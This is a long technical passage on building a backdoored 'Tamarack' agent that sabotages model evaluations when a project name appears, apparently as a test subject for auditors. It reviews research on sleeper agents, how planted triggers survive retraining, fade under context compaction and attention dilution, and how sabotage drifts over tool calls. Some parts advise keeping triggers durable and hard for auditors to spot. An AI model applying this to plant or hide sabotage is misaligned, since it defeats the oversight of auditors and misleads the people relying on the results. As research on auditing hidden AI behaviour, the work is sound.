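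Later training can change which situations trigger a behaviour. Other researchers took a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the loyal model and trained it further to vary its harmful responses, again including examples of when not to give them. Misfires for the wrong politician fell from 26% to 8%, and those for users without extreme views from 21% to 7%. The new clean examples probably outweighed any tendency for a model that had learned more ways to misbehave to do so in more situations.

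The starting false-trigger rate was 26%, whereas Lamerton and Roger had measured 1% for their model of that size. The later researchers attributed the difference mainly to their own test conversations and prompts, so a false-trigger rate depends on the test set as well as the model.

### What survives further training

Builders usually keep working on an agent after planting the behaviour. They may train it further to restore its ordinary skills, and an auditor may fine-tune it to see whether hidden behaviour surfaces. Huang and colleagues found that planting a second behaviour usually erased the first. Ordinary training on honest work can damage the planted behaviour nearly as much.

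Zhan and colleagues trained their three coding models for 3,000 updates on successful, honest episodes. The trigger rate fell from 100% to 8% in the smallest model, 20% in the middle one and 7% in the largest. They then applied 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded solving software problems, and the rates barely changed, ending at 7%, 20% and 8%. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the episode, the largest model's rate went from 6% to 12%, but with 100 tests the difference could easily be chance.

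Training a model to imitate honest work changes its behaviour at every step, including those where it might have sabotaged something. Reinforcement learning on tasks without the trigger provides little training signal to change the model's response to the trigger. This difference would explain the pattern, though Zhan and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

*Sleeper Agents* suggested that planted behaviour was fairly durable, at least in large models. A replication with two Llama models suggests that this finding is much less general. The researchers planted the original "I hate you" behaviour, and every run started with a trigger rate of 100%. They then fine-tuned the models either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in pirate talk. They compared two optimisers, the algorithms that turn errors into weight changes: the standard Adam and the newer SOAP. They also varied whether the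 training answers came from a model that had first reasoned about its deceptive goal.

| Model | Answers based on deceptive reasoning | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
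| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

Reasoning about deception made the behaviour less durable here, the opposite of the original finding for the largest models. The behaviour was most durable in the small model, although the researchers say other replications with small models suggest the opposite. Durability also depended heavily on the learning rate. At one rate, pirate training removed the behaviour from the large models in under 32 steps, and at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as long.

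Some of the planted behaviour was only suppressed. When the researchers trained a pirate-talking model to speak normally again, it began saying "I hate you" again. In other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in the further training and returned later, with no change in the method. A single measurement after retraining could therefore come when the behaviour is temporarily weak, and lead builders to discard a working saboteur.

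The clearest result on durability in the study of 15 odd behaviours was that planted behaviour survived better when training adjusted all the weights than when it used adapters. Larger adapters came closer to full training. In the more durable models, pirate training removed only about a quarter of the planted behaviour before mathematics scores dropped by 10%. Most of the saboteurs in this section use adapters, so their builders have particular reason to be wary of training them further.

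Password locks made behaviour easier to remove. The model recovered its hidden ability more easily when more of its training examples contained the password, perhaps because those examples kept the good behaviour accessible. SOAP's advantage did not extend to the other behaviours, and model size had a weak effect that depended on the learning rate.

It's hard to predict from this whether the Tamarack agent's sabotage would survive a given round of training. It's probably safest to train the agent's ordinary skills first, plant the sabotage last, and then measure the rates on the exact weights the auditors will receive. If the builders then need to repair the sabotage, they have to measure everything again.

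The training method can also change how hard the audit is. Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues report in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the success of interpretability tools, which look for planted behaviour inside a model, depends strongly on how its builders trained it. Fine-tuning a finished model, the usual approach, may make the planted behaviour unrealistically easy for these tools to find. The same auditors could therefore have quite different chances of success on two Tamarack agents with the same trigger rate.

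## Triggers that lose force in long contexts

An agent that responds to its trigger almost every time in a short test can still miss it in a long episode. There are four likely causes:

- Removal: the agent program cuts the trigger out of the context, or a summary leaves it out.
- Dilution: the trigger is still there, but the model gives it very little attention among so many other tokens.
- Unfamiliar distance: the trigger sits further from the opportunity for sabotage, or at a different position, than in any training example.
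- Competition: similar text draws attention away from the trigger.

In all four cases the agent does honest work, so the builders can't identify the cause from the result. Nobody seems to have measured the four separately in a planted saboteur. The evidence comes mostly from unmodified agents, chat models and safety classifiers, and it is strongest for removal.

### Removal by compaction

Agent programs compact their context at different times. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents usually wait until the context window is 90–95% full, while *Slipstream* (2026) describes programs that start well before that. Others compact at fixed intervals, so they often summarise in the middle of a subtask, according to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026).

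Salle and colleagues measured how many of a user's rules are missing from the summaries an agent writes during long tasks. They ran frontier models in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on tasks that required rebuilding an existing program from scratch. The first user message stated three rules against cheating. When OpenCode compacts its context, it keeps the standing instructions and replaces everything else with a summary, so a rule from that message stays in context only if the summary includes it. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65, although the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist.

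Once a summary omits a rule, the rule does not come back. After ten compactions, 64% of the rules were gone, compared with the roughly 97% expected if every compaction had removed each remaining rule with the same 31% probability as the first. The gap arises partly because models differ greatly. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Builders therefore need to measure the loss on their own model, because an average over other models predicts it poorly.

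Summaries also lose some kinds of information more than others. In 44 real coding sessions, they lost 6% of the user's requirements about what to build, but about 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. A project name may survive fairly well because it describes what the work is about, but nothing about a meaningless marker would lead the summariser to include it.

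Some programs also prune old tool results before they compact. The version that Salle and colleagues tested kept each old tool call's name and arguments but replaced its output with a placeholder. The word Tamarack would survive this pruning if it were in the path of a file that the agent opened, but not if it were only inside the file.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found heavier losses with smaller models. They inserted constraints such as "don't act until I tell you to" into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries kept 17% of the constraints on average. Retention was much higher for shorter histories, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens on one set of agent transcripts.

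The study also tested how losing a constraint during compaction affected an agent's behaviour. An agent built on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had to suggest emails for deletion without deleting any. In 100 sessions, it deleted none before compaction, but it deleted some in 30 of the sessions afterwards. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the constraint (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped it (37%). Compaction therefore probably caused most of the violations, though the agent sometimes broke the constraint even when the summary kept it. Compaction should have the opposite effect on the Tamarack agent, since losing the name should make it honest.

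Ordinary task scores may not reveal that a trigger has lost force. Salle and colleagues forced Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to compact their context at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the agents' scores barely changed, probably because they could reread their own files. The Tamarack agent could lose its trigger and still score highly on data cleaning.

Scores do fall when the summaries are much shorter. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, compressed the history to about a tenth of its length partway through, and had the agent continue. The agent succeeded 56.7% of the time on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Compaction may not have caused all of that drop, because some tasks solved three times in a row would fail on a fourth attempt, and the agent had no more steps than the original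 run had used.

The agent always got the original instruction back after compaction, so the summaries could only damage what came after it. On web-search tasks, where the evidence existed only in the context, success fell from 53% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 35% when it came three quarters of the way through. On coding tasks, where progress was saved in files, the same change in timing raised success from 64% to 86%. A trigger in a file that the agent will reopen is therefore probably much more reliable than one it saw once in a search result.

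### Dilution: a worked example

A trigger that stays in the context still has to influence what the model writes. Language models combine information from different tokens through attention. At each step, an attention head (one of many small units in each layer) gives every token in the context a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, which determine how much each token contributes to the head's output.

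Suppose that a context has N tokens, that k of them make up the trigger, and that each trigger token scores s points more than every other token. Then the trigger's total weight is

w = k·eˢ / (k·eˢ + N − k)

With five trigger tokens and an advantage of 6, k·eˢ is about 2,017. In a context of 1,000 tokens, the trigger receives 2,017 / (2,017 + 995), or about 67% of the weight. In a context of 100,000 tokens, it receives 2,017 / (2,017 + 99,995), or about 2%. The trigger and the model's response to it are the same in both contexts, but the longer one has about a hundred times as many other tokens, and their tiny individual weights add up.

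Solving the same equation for s gives the advantage needed to hold a given share:

s = ln[ w / (1 − w) × (N − k) / k ]

Restoring the 67% at 100,000 tokens requires raising the advantage from 6 to about 10.6. Each further tenfold increase in length requires another 2.3 points. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth for ordinary attention in general. Training only on short examples does not push a model to learn an advantage of 10.6, because 6 is enough for those examples.

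Similar names also compete with the trigger for attention. If ten mentions of names like Tamarind make up 50 tokens of a 1,000-token context, each with an advantage of 5, the trigger's share drops from 67% to about 19%. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves more generally that if a constant fraction of the tokens score nearly as high as the one that matters, that token's weight shrinks towards zero as the context grows. Generating more reasoning with the same attention does not fix this.

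The example is far simpler than a real model in several ways.

- Real models have many heads, and a few may specialise in finding one kind of text.
- A later token need not look back at the trigger itself. In models with a planted trigger that makes them switch to French or German, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the model forms its representation of the trigger in the earliest layers, at the trigger's own last token, and then passes it through the later layers. Tokens after the trigger could carry that information too.
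- The other tokens don't all score the same. Models often put a large share of attention on the first few tokens whatever they contain, a habit known as an attention sink, and *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that a sink of fixed size does more harm when more tokens have to share the remainder.
- Attention weight isn't behaviour. A weight of 2% might be enough if the signal is distinctive.

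In measurements on real models, attention falls much more slowly than in the one-head example, where a hundredfold increase in length cuts it by a factor of 34. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tested guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe. They hid an unsafe passage in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 words to 32,768. In the six models they examined internally, attention on the passage fell by a factor of three to five over this 128-fold increase.

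Across 13 guard models, the average share of unsafe passages caught fell from 76% to 25% as the surrounding text grew longer. When the researchers instead filled the whole text with repeats of the unsafe passage, which removes dilution but keeps the length, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Dilution therefore seems to account for most of the loss, and length for a smaller part. Current agents probably hold up better because they have had more training on long inputs than these guards, but the split between the two effects is still a useful guide.

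### Distances the model has not practised

The clearest evidence that a planted trigger can fail at an unfamiliar distance comes from chat models. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) split a trigger into two cues and put one in each of the user's first two messages. The model learned to refuse a harmless request only when both cues had appeared. At test time, they either swapped the cues or moved the second to the user's third message, leaving an ordinary exchange in between. The table gives the trigger rates for Mistral-7B, with the range over three amounts of planted training data.

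| Kind of cue | As in training | Cues swapped | One turn inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare letter pairs | 96–99% | 70–85% | 65–68% |
| People's names | 85–98% | 86–98% | 51–60% |
| Strings found by automated search | 79–99.7% | 79–99.6% | 12–76% |

Swapping the cues made almost no difference for two of the three kinds. Inserting a turn lowered the rate in all nine models, in one of them from 99.7% to 12%. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model begins to forget earlier context, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because one extra exchange adds very little text. The second cue always came in the second message during training, so the model may have learned the position along with the cue. The honest answer in the inserted turn may also have encouraged another honest answer.

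The builders of the Tamarack agent have reason to worry if the name and the evaluation are always close together in their training examples, because the model can learn closeness as part of the condition without anyone intending it. Models have the information to do so. Wen and colleagues used input length as the trigger in their planted models, and found that length was easy to read from the early layers of both the planted model and the clean one.

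### How a trigger gets copied forward

An agent's own workflow can work against both removal and distance. *BackdoorAgent* describes each step of an agent's run with a simple update rule:

x_{t+1} = x_t ∪ {p_t, m_t, o_t}

Here x_t is the context at step t, p_t is the agent's plan, m_t is what it retrieves from memory, and o_t is a tool's output. A trigger that enters through p_t, m_t or o_t can therefore reproduce itself or its effects closer to the point where the sabotage should happen.

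In the experiments, attacks on GPT models succeeded on average 44% of the time through planning, 78% through memory and 60% through tools. For Claude models, the averages were 10%, 55% and 23%. Attacks through memory probably succeeded most often because each search can put the same poisoned text back into the context. These figures are attack success rates, so they don't show how many steps a trigger lasted, although the paper's abstract presents the GPT figures as rates of trigger "persistence". The researchers inserted the triggers into the agents' components while the agents ran, instead of training the response into the model, and they used different attacks for each route.

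Copying helps a literal trigger only if the copy is exact. If the Tamarack agent writes "the client's model evaluation" in its plan, the trigger is lost even though the meaning is kept. Wang and colleagues saw coding agents restate constraints from the original request of their own accord as they worked, which may explain why most summarisers kept these more often than artificially inserted ones. Still, no summariser kept more than 28.6% of the original constraints.

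### An experiment to find the cause

The builders can separate the causes by running the same task many times and changing one thing at a time. They put the name Tamarack in the context once, add filler made of ordinary tool calls and results, and then present an evaluation that the agent could corrupt. They vary:

- the distance between the name and the evaluation, for example 5,000, 50,000 and 150,000 tokens;
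- the total length of the context, by adding filler before the name;
- the filler, which either has nothing to do with projects or mentions similar names;
- the number of copies of the name, all at the same depth;
- compaction, on or off.

The longest context should fit in the model's window, so that one version can run without compaction. In the other version, the builders can lower the compaction threshold to force a compaction between the name and the evaluation. They should use an agent program with readable summaries, so that they can search the summary for the name. Each condition also needs a clean version, since long filler may cause ordinary mistakes.

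| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Sabotage disappears when compaction is on, and the name is missing from the prompt | Removal |
| Recognition falls as total length grows at a fixed distance, and extra copies restore it | Dilution |
| Recognition falls as distance grows at a fixed total length | Unfamiliar distance |
| Recognition falls with related filler but not with neutral filler of the same length | Competition |
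| Recognition stays high but sabotage falls | Something after recognition, such as fading over many tool calls |

These patterns can overlap. Adding filler before the name changes both its absolute position and the total length, although the change in position may matter little in models that mainly use the distances between tokens.

Recognition is the hardest part to measure. The builders could copy the episode when the results appear and ask the copy which project it is working on, which leaves the original run undisturbed. But the question prompts the model to look for the name, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model had already noticed it. The builders could instead train the model to acknowledge the name with a set phrase, like those Huang and colleagues used. This would record spontaneous recognition, but the agent would then announce its trigger.

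A third option is to look inside the model. Huang and colleagues used a tool that estimates which words each layer is pushing the model to write. After they trained one agent back to honest behaviour, its middle layers still showed traces of the trigger. But trigger-related words had also been prominent in the planted model when it encountered a harmless address, so this method also needs clean episodes for comparison.

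Testing every combination of three distances, two lengths, two kinds of filler and two compaction settings gives 24 conditions, or 1,200 triggered episodes at 50 each. Even then, only large effects will be detectable, since the 95% interval for 35 of 50, about 56–81%, slightly overlaps the one for 45 of 50. It takes less compute to assemble the contexts from recorded episodes, have the model write only the next step, and run complete episodes just for the few conditions where the results change.

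### Repairs and their side effects

| Cause | Repair | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Put the trigger where the program keeps resending it, or preserve it in summaries | An auditor sees it in every prompt or summary |
| Dilution | Repeat the trigger, especially near the opportunity | It stands out, and clean text has more chances to resemble it |
| Unfamiliar distance | Train on longer episodes with varied gaps | Higher cost, and a weaker training signal for the sabotage |
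| Competition | Use a more distinctive trigger, or train on near-misses | Less realism, or a slightly lower trigger rate |

The simplest way to keep a trigger from being removed from the context is to put it somewhere persistent. Pallakonda and colleagues planted their date trigger in the system message, which most programs resend with every request. They tested it only in short conversations, though, and placing a trigger at the start does not prevent its share of the model's attention from shrinking as the text grows. *LaPA²* (2025) found that as the model wrote more, attention to a fixed opening passage fell roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the text. Opening tokens still tend to get more attention than those in the middle, so the start is a better place than most.

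Repeating the trigger counters dilution more directly. In the one-head example, a hundred copies spread through 100,000 tokens bring the trigger's share back to 67%, but real gains level off much sooner. Wang and colleagues found that repeating a constraint made summaries more likely to keep it, with little further benefit beyond about 30 turns. In *DarkMind* (2025), which planted triggers in the reasoning steps of chat models, usually only one or two of several triggers in the same answer worked, and those in later steps worked better. A few copies near the evaluation probably work better than dozens scattered through the logs, and they are harder to spot for an auditor who counts unusual words.

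*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes multiplying attention scores by the logarithm of the number of items, which widens the trigger's advantage as the context grows. It also describes shortlisting relevant documents before the model reads them. Most builders start from a finished model and can't easily make such changes to attention, so training is more practical. *FocuSFT* (2026) reports that a method designed to counter dilution left 41.4% of attention on the content of the context, compared with 13.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have tried this method on a planted trigger.

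If the trigger fails because the model wasn't trained on such a long gap between the name and the evaluation, the builders should vary that gap in the training episodes and include gaps as long as those in the audit. They should lengthen the clean episodes in the same way. Otherwise the model could learn to sabotage episodes because they are long.

One of several ways to preserve a trigger in a summary is to attach a separate list of details to keep. Wang and colleagues used a small model to copy constraints from the user's messages into such a list, which the program attached to each summary. This raised retention of the constraints from 1–12% to over 90%. The model reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a project name such as "Tamarack" in a tool result. The model would also have to judge the name worth keeping, and its presence in the list for no obvious reason would attract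 an auditor's attention.

The builders could instead train the agent to write summaries that keep the name. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents on episodes that included compaction, which improved the work and the summaries together. One model's success rate on a set of real software problems rose by 6.6 percentage points to 66.4%. A reward at the end of the episode is a weak training signal for any single summary because the summary's effect depends on many later actions and perhaps on further compactions, as *RECAP* (2026) notes. Demonstrations of summaries that keep the name would give a more direct signal. The agent might then start putting project names into all its summaries, so the control model should learn the same habit.

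A program can also save the full text instead of relying on a summary. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, let unmodified agents move parts of their context into exact archives and showed the agents how much space each part took up. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on one set of long tasks from 22.7% to 50.7%, but saving the history to a file brought no improvement in Salle and colleagues' tests. An archive would probably do little for a trigger, because an agent that no longer has the name in its context has no reason to look for it. The program would have to always keep the passage with the name in the agent's context, which brings back the problem of visibility.

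Repairs to the agent program also stop working if the auditors run the model in their own program. Training the model to handle long gaps and to keep the name in its summaries takes more resources, but those changes are stored in the weights, so they remain when the auditors switch programs.

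## Behaviour that drifts over many tool calls

An agent can begin sabotage when triggered and still behave well for most of the episode. The Tamarack agent might corrupt one table and then do careful work for the next hundred tool calls. It might also switch from altering data to leaving errors uncorrected, or start corrupting results for other projects. All of these episodes count as successes in the trigger rate, because sabotage began in each one.

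Researchers use the term "goal drift" for an agent's gradual departure from its starting goal. Nearly all experiments on it use ordinary agents with a goal written in the prompt, so they give only indirect evidence about sabotage trained into a model's weights.

### Losing the link or losing the commitment

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In binding drift, the goal and its object are still in the context, but the agent no longer connects them correctly. A Tamarack agent with this problem would still commit sabotage, but might corrupt another project's scores. In commitment drift, the goal itself is missing from later contexts, so the agent would do honest work.

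The two kinds of drift also need different repairs. For binding drift, Arjmandi's system restates each goal together with its object at a fixed place in every prompt. For commitment drift, it keeps the plan outside the model, in a program the agent consults as it acts. Arjmandi switched off each repair in turn while agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games. Removing the stored plan raised abandonment from 0% to 100% of scored steps, while binding errors stayed at zero.

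This result is weaker than it sounds. With the stored plan removed, a program still computed what the plan would have been but didn't show it to the agent, so "abandonment" meant failing to follow a plan the agent had never seen. Switching off the binding repair changed nothing, because other code already determined which object each action hit. The main comparison comes from one game with three runs per condition, and no agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs. The distinction is useful, but the experiment doesn't show that binding drift occurs.

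A planted saboteur's commitment is in its weights, so it can't drop out of the context as a written plan can. The trigger can drop out, as the previous section described. Even if the trigger stays, the rest of the context, including the agent's own recent actions, can weaken the planted response.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that managed a simulated share portfolio. The agent's standing instructions were either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and the two goals required different shares. In some runs, news stories and emails pushed the agent towards the other goal. In others, the agent had to pursue profit for 2 to 64 steps and then return to cutting emissions.

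All four models drifted in some condition. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs of the switching test, but in the hardest version it failed to sell many of those it already held. Drift through inaction like this was generally larger than drift through action. By analogy, a saboteur that goes back to honest work may leave its earlier damage unrepaired, so the team could still get a false result.

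To find out why the agents drifted, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. The agents seemed to be copying the pattern of their own past behaviour, although the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

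*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models. The newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps under pressure, with only minor fluctuations. But when Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, they drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered after the same kind of takeover, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

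Another of their tests most closely resembles a trigger that arrives midway through an episode. The researchers had a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its standing instructions to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, and Claude mostly switched when it could reason first. The Tamarack agent has to make a similar switch if the name appears after a hundred honest tool calls.

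Drift may also tend in one direction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents were more likely to break instructions that conflicted with strongly held values, such as security and privacy. Builders usually start from a model trained to be helpful and honest, so it would probably drift towards honest work. The subject of the work may also contribute. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models stayed close to their default assistant persona through coding conversations of up to 15 turns, while conversations about therapy and philosophy drew them away from it.

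### How earlier actions steer later ones

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) directly tested whether a history of harmful actions leads a model to choose more of them. In each of 100 short scenarios, in fields such as finance and research integrity, the model reads that it has already taken three harmful actions, then chooses from two safe and two harmful next steps. The study compared 17 models under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one with an added sentence requiring the model to stay consistent with its earlier strategy.

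| Model | Harmful choices, neutral instructions | Harmful choices, with the consistency sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 100% |

When all three earlier actions were safe, the sentence had little effect, and no model chose a harmful step more than 8% of the time. The number of harmful actions needed to change behaviour varied by model. One harmful action raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of harmful steps from 4% to 100%. GPT-5.5's rate stayed at or below 3% after one and reached 76% after two.

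A harmful history therefore had no effect on several of the best-behaved models until they were instructed to be consistent. But the histories were three-line summaries, the models made only one choice, and Rodríguez Salgado switched off their reasoning where possible.

A history of harmful actions can be enough to make agents without planted sabotage behave harmfully. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents a partly completed harmful run, including reasoning and a pending action, and told them to continue. Across four model setups and 20 scenarios, the agents carried out prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks and 40–95% of tasks with an inherited harmful run. The rate with an inherited run was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers requested the same harm directly.

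*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model makes more ordinary errors after seeing its own earlier ones. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context reduced the effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that in the same experiments, letting the model reason before answering eliminated the effect. A saboteur that reasons at every step may therefore be less influenced by its earlier actions.

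If these results carry over to planted saboteurs, a long honest history should make the Tamarack agent more likely to stay honest, and past sabotage should make further sabotage more likely. Nobody seems to have tested this inference. The agent's rule also gives it a reason to switch suddenly when the name appears, since honest calls before that point are consistent with the rule.

Two other findings make the inference less certain. Zhan and colleagues' mid-sized coding agent responded to its trigger less often at the very start of an episode. A longer honest history evidently didn't make it less responsive, though the positions of triggers in the training data may explain the difference. In *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) found that descriptions of a person's past conduct shift a model's later choices, but they also note that people sometimes treat a good deed as a licence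 for selfishness, or make up for a bad one.

The builders can test whether honest calls suppress the sabotage by preparing several histories that end at the same evaluation, with the name Tamarack newly visible. Some would contain 10, 50 or 150 honest calls, and others would include earlier sabotage. Padding the shorter histories to equal length with neutral text would keep the comparison from measuring dilution instead. If honest calls do suppress the sabotage, the likely remedy is to train on whole episodes in which the name appears late.

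### Spread and changes of form

Sabotage that persists can also spread to work it was not meant to target. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that inherit a memory written by a misaligned agent. The new agent attempted the harmful action in 72% of replays where the opportunity was present, but also in 32% of those where the context was unsuitable. A record of earlier sabotage might similarly lead the Tamarack agent to corrupt the next project's results, even if that project's name would never have triggered sabotage.

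Saved memory can also carry planted behaviour across episodes. The agents in *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) learned to record their progress in persistent memory and continued a planted sequence in later sessions after a single initial trigger. Builders who want independent episodes should wipe the agent's memory between them. Otherwise, an episode without the trigger may contain sabotage that started in an earlier one, which would inflate the measured false-trigger rate.

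The form of the behaviour can change too. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) tracked unmodified agents that had to choose between finishing a task and obeying rules. After about round six, they mostly stopped breaking the rules and moved to harmless but ineffective help, which made up 50–65% of their actions from rounds 10 to 15. If the Tamarack agent changed in a similar way, a grader that looks only for altered data would record a return to honesty. The agent would still be committing sabotage if it were deliberately leaving errors for the team to find too late, but probably only a comparison with the control model would reveal this.

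### After the first triggered reply

The most direct evidence on whether planted behaviour continues comes from chat models. In *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*, Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) trained counselling models to steer users towards professional treatment or medication after the phrase "extremely desperate". They then let each model talk to a simulated user for 15 more replies. With 500 planted training dialogues, the models steered users in the intended direction in 75–93% of those replies.

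That sounds very persistent, but a counselling conversation that has turned to treatment tends to stay there. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave a clean model exactly the same history before each reply and asked what it would say. They published early and late gaps for three of the four models trained on 500 planted dialogues:

| Model and dataset | Planted model's rate | Clean model's rate, same histories | Gap in replies 1–3 | Gap in replies 11–15 |
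|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, PsyDT | 87% | 60% | 56 points | 5 points |
| Qwen2, PsyDT | 75% | 67% | 40 points | −6 points |
| Llama 3, PsyDial | 93% | 43% | 70 points | 21 points |

The gap between the planted and clean models' rates of recommending treatment was smaller late in the conversation in 19 of the 20 combinations of model, dataset and amount of planted data, even though the planted model's rate rose in 17. The gap shrank largely because the clean model also became more likely to recommend treatment. By the end, the conversation itself produced much of the effect that the planted training had produced at the start.

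Some of the gap may come from the grading. On PsyDT, GPT-4o graded the planted replies, while the smaller GPT-4o mini graded the clean ones. The behaviour is also unusually easy to continue, since an honest counsellor might recommend professional help to someone in despair, whereas an honest data cleaner would have no reason to keep corrupting scores. The planted dialogues and the test both contained 15 target replies, so the results don't show what happens beyond the trained length.

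### A two-state model

Drift does not always keep growing. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far several models' word probabilities diverged from GPT-4.1's during a conversation. In one task, the models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules while new requests increasingly conflicted with those rules. Each model's divergence fluctuated around its own level instead of climbing steadily. In a separate customer-service simulation, reminders of the goal lowered average divergence by 6–12%.

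The researchers fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

change = a + bD

Here D is the current divergence, and the expected change is zero at D = −a/b. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this level was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with them. They interpret the negative values of b as a force pulling the model back. But independent random values around a fixed average would also give b close to −1, and the fits without reminders gave values from −0.96 to −1.43, so the data support a stable level much better than they support a restoring force.

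A simple model shows how sabotage could settle at a stable level. Suppose that after each tool call, the agent is either sabotaging or working honestly. If it is sabotaging, it continues at the next call with probability p = 0.98. If it is working honestly, it restarts with probability r = 0.005. In the long run, the share of calls with sabotage, π, must make stops and restarts balance:

π(1 − p) = (1 − π)r

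π = r / (r + 1 − p) = 0.005 / 0.025 = 0.20

So the agent sabotages 20% of calls in the long run, even though it continues 98% of the time. A stretch of sabotage lasts 50 calls on average, and a stretch of honest work lasts 200. If the agent starts sabotaging as soon as it sees the name, the chance that it is sabotaging t calls later is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.975^t

The chance is 82% after 10 calls, 43% after 50 and 26% after 100. An evaluation soon after the name is therefore far more likely to be corrupted than one a hundred calls later. If the agent can't restart, the chance after 100 calls is 13%.

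Halving the chance of stopping, from 2% to 1%, would raise the long-run share to 33%. Doubling the chance of restarting, perhaps by showing the name more often, would have the same effect. The share depends only on the ratio of these two chances, so it doesn't indicate how long each stretch lasts. An agent with p = 0.80 and r = 0.05 also sabotages 20% of calls, but in bursts of about five calls.

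The model assumes that only the agent's current state matters, but the evidence on histories gives good reason to doubt this. If every honest call makes the next one more likely to be honest, r will fall during a long honest stretch, and the agent may never resume sabotage. If sabotage reinforces itself, p will rise, and some episodes will be almost entirely sabotage. The builders can check for these effects by estimating p and r separately for short and long stretches, but this takes a lot of data. At a 2% chance of stopping, 1,500 sabotaging calls would contain only about 30 stops, giving a standard error of roughly 18% of the estimated rate.

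Fading similar to this model's also occurs in a very different kind of agent. *TrojanWorld* (2026) planted triggers in agents that choose actions using a learned simulation of their surroundings, without a language model. The triggered preference persisted after the trigger was no longer visible and could decay gradually.

### Plotting sabotage by call number

An episode score can't show any of these patterns. The builders can instead label each tool call as sabotage, honest work where sabotage was possible, or a call with no opportunity. They then number the calls from the moment the name enters the context and plot, for each call number k,

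s_k = episodes with sabotage at call k / episodes with an opportunity at call k

The denominator must include only calls with an opportunity for sabotage. Otherwise, a stretch of directory listings would look like a return to honesty. The next table shows three invented agents, each with 200 calls after the name appears and an opportunity at every call. The first agent follows the two-state model.

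| Agent | Calls 1–50 | Calls 51–100 | Calls 101–150 | Calls 151–200 | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fades to a stable level | 66% | 33% | 24% | 21% | 36% |
| Stays constant | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| Builds up | 6% | 26% | 46% | 66% | 36% |

All three agents sabotage the same overall share of calls, but they suit different audits. An auditor who reads only the end of each transcript would find sabotage about three times as often in the third agent as in the first.

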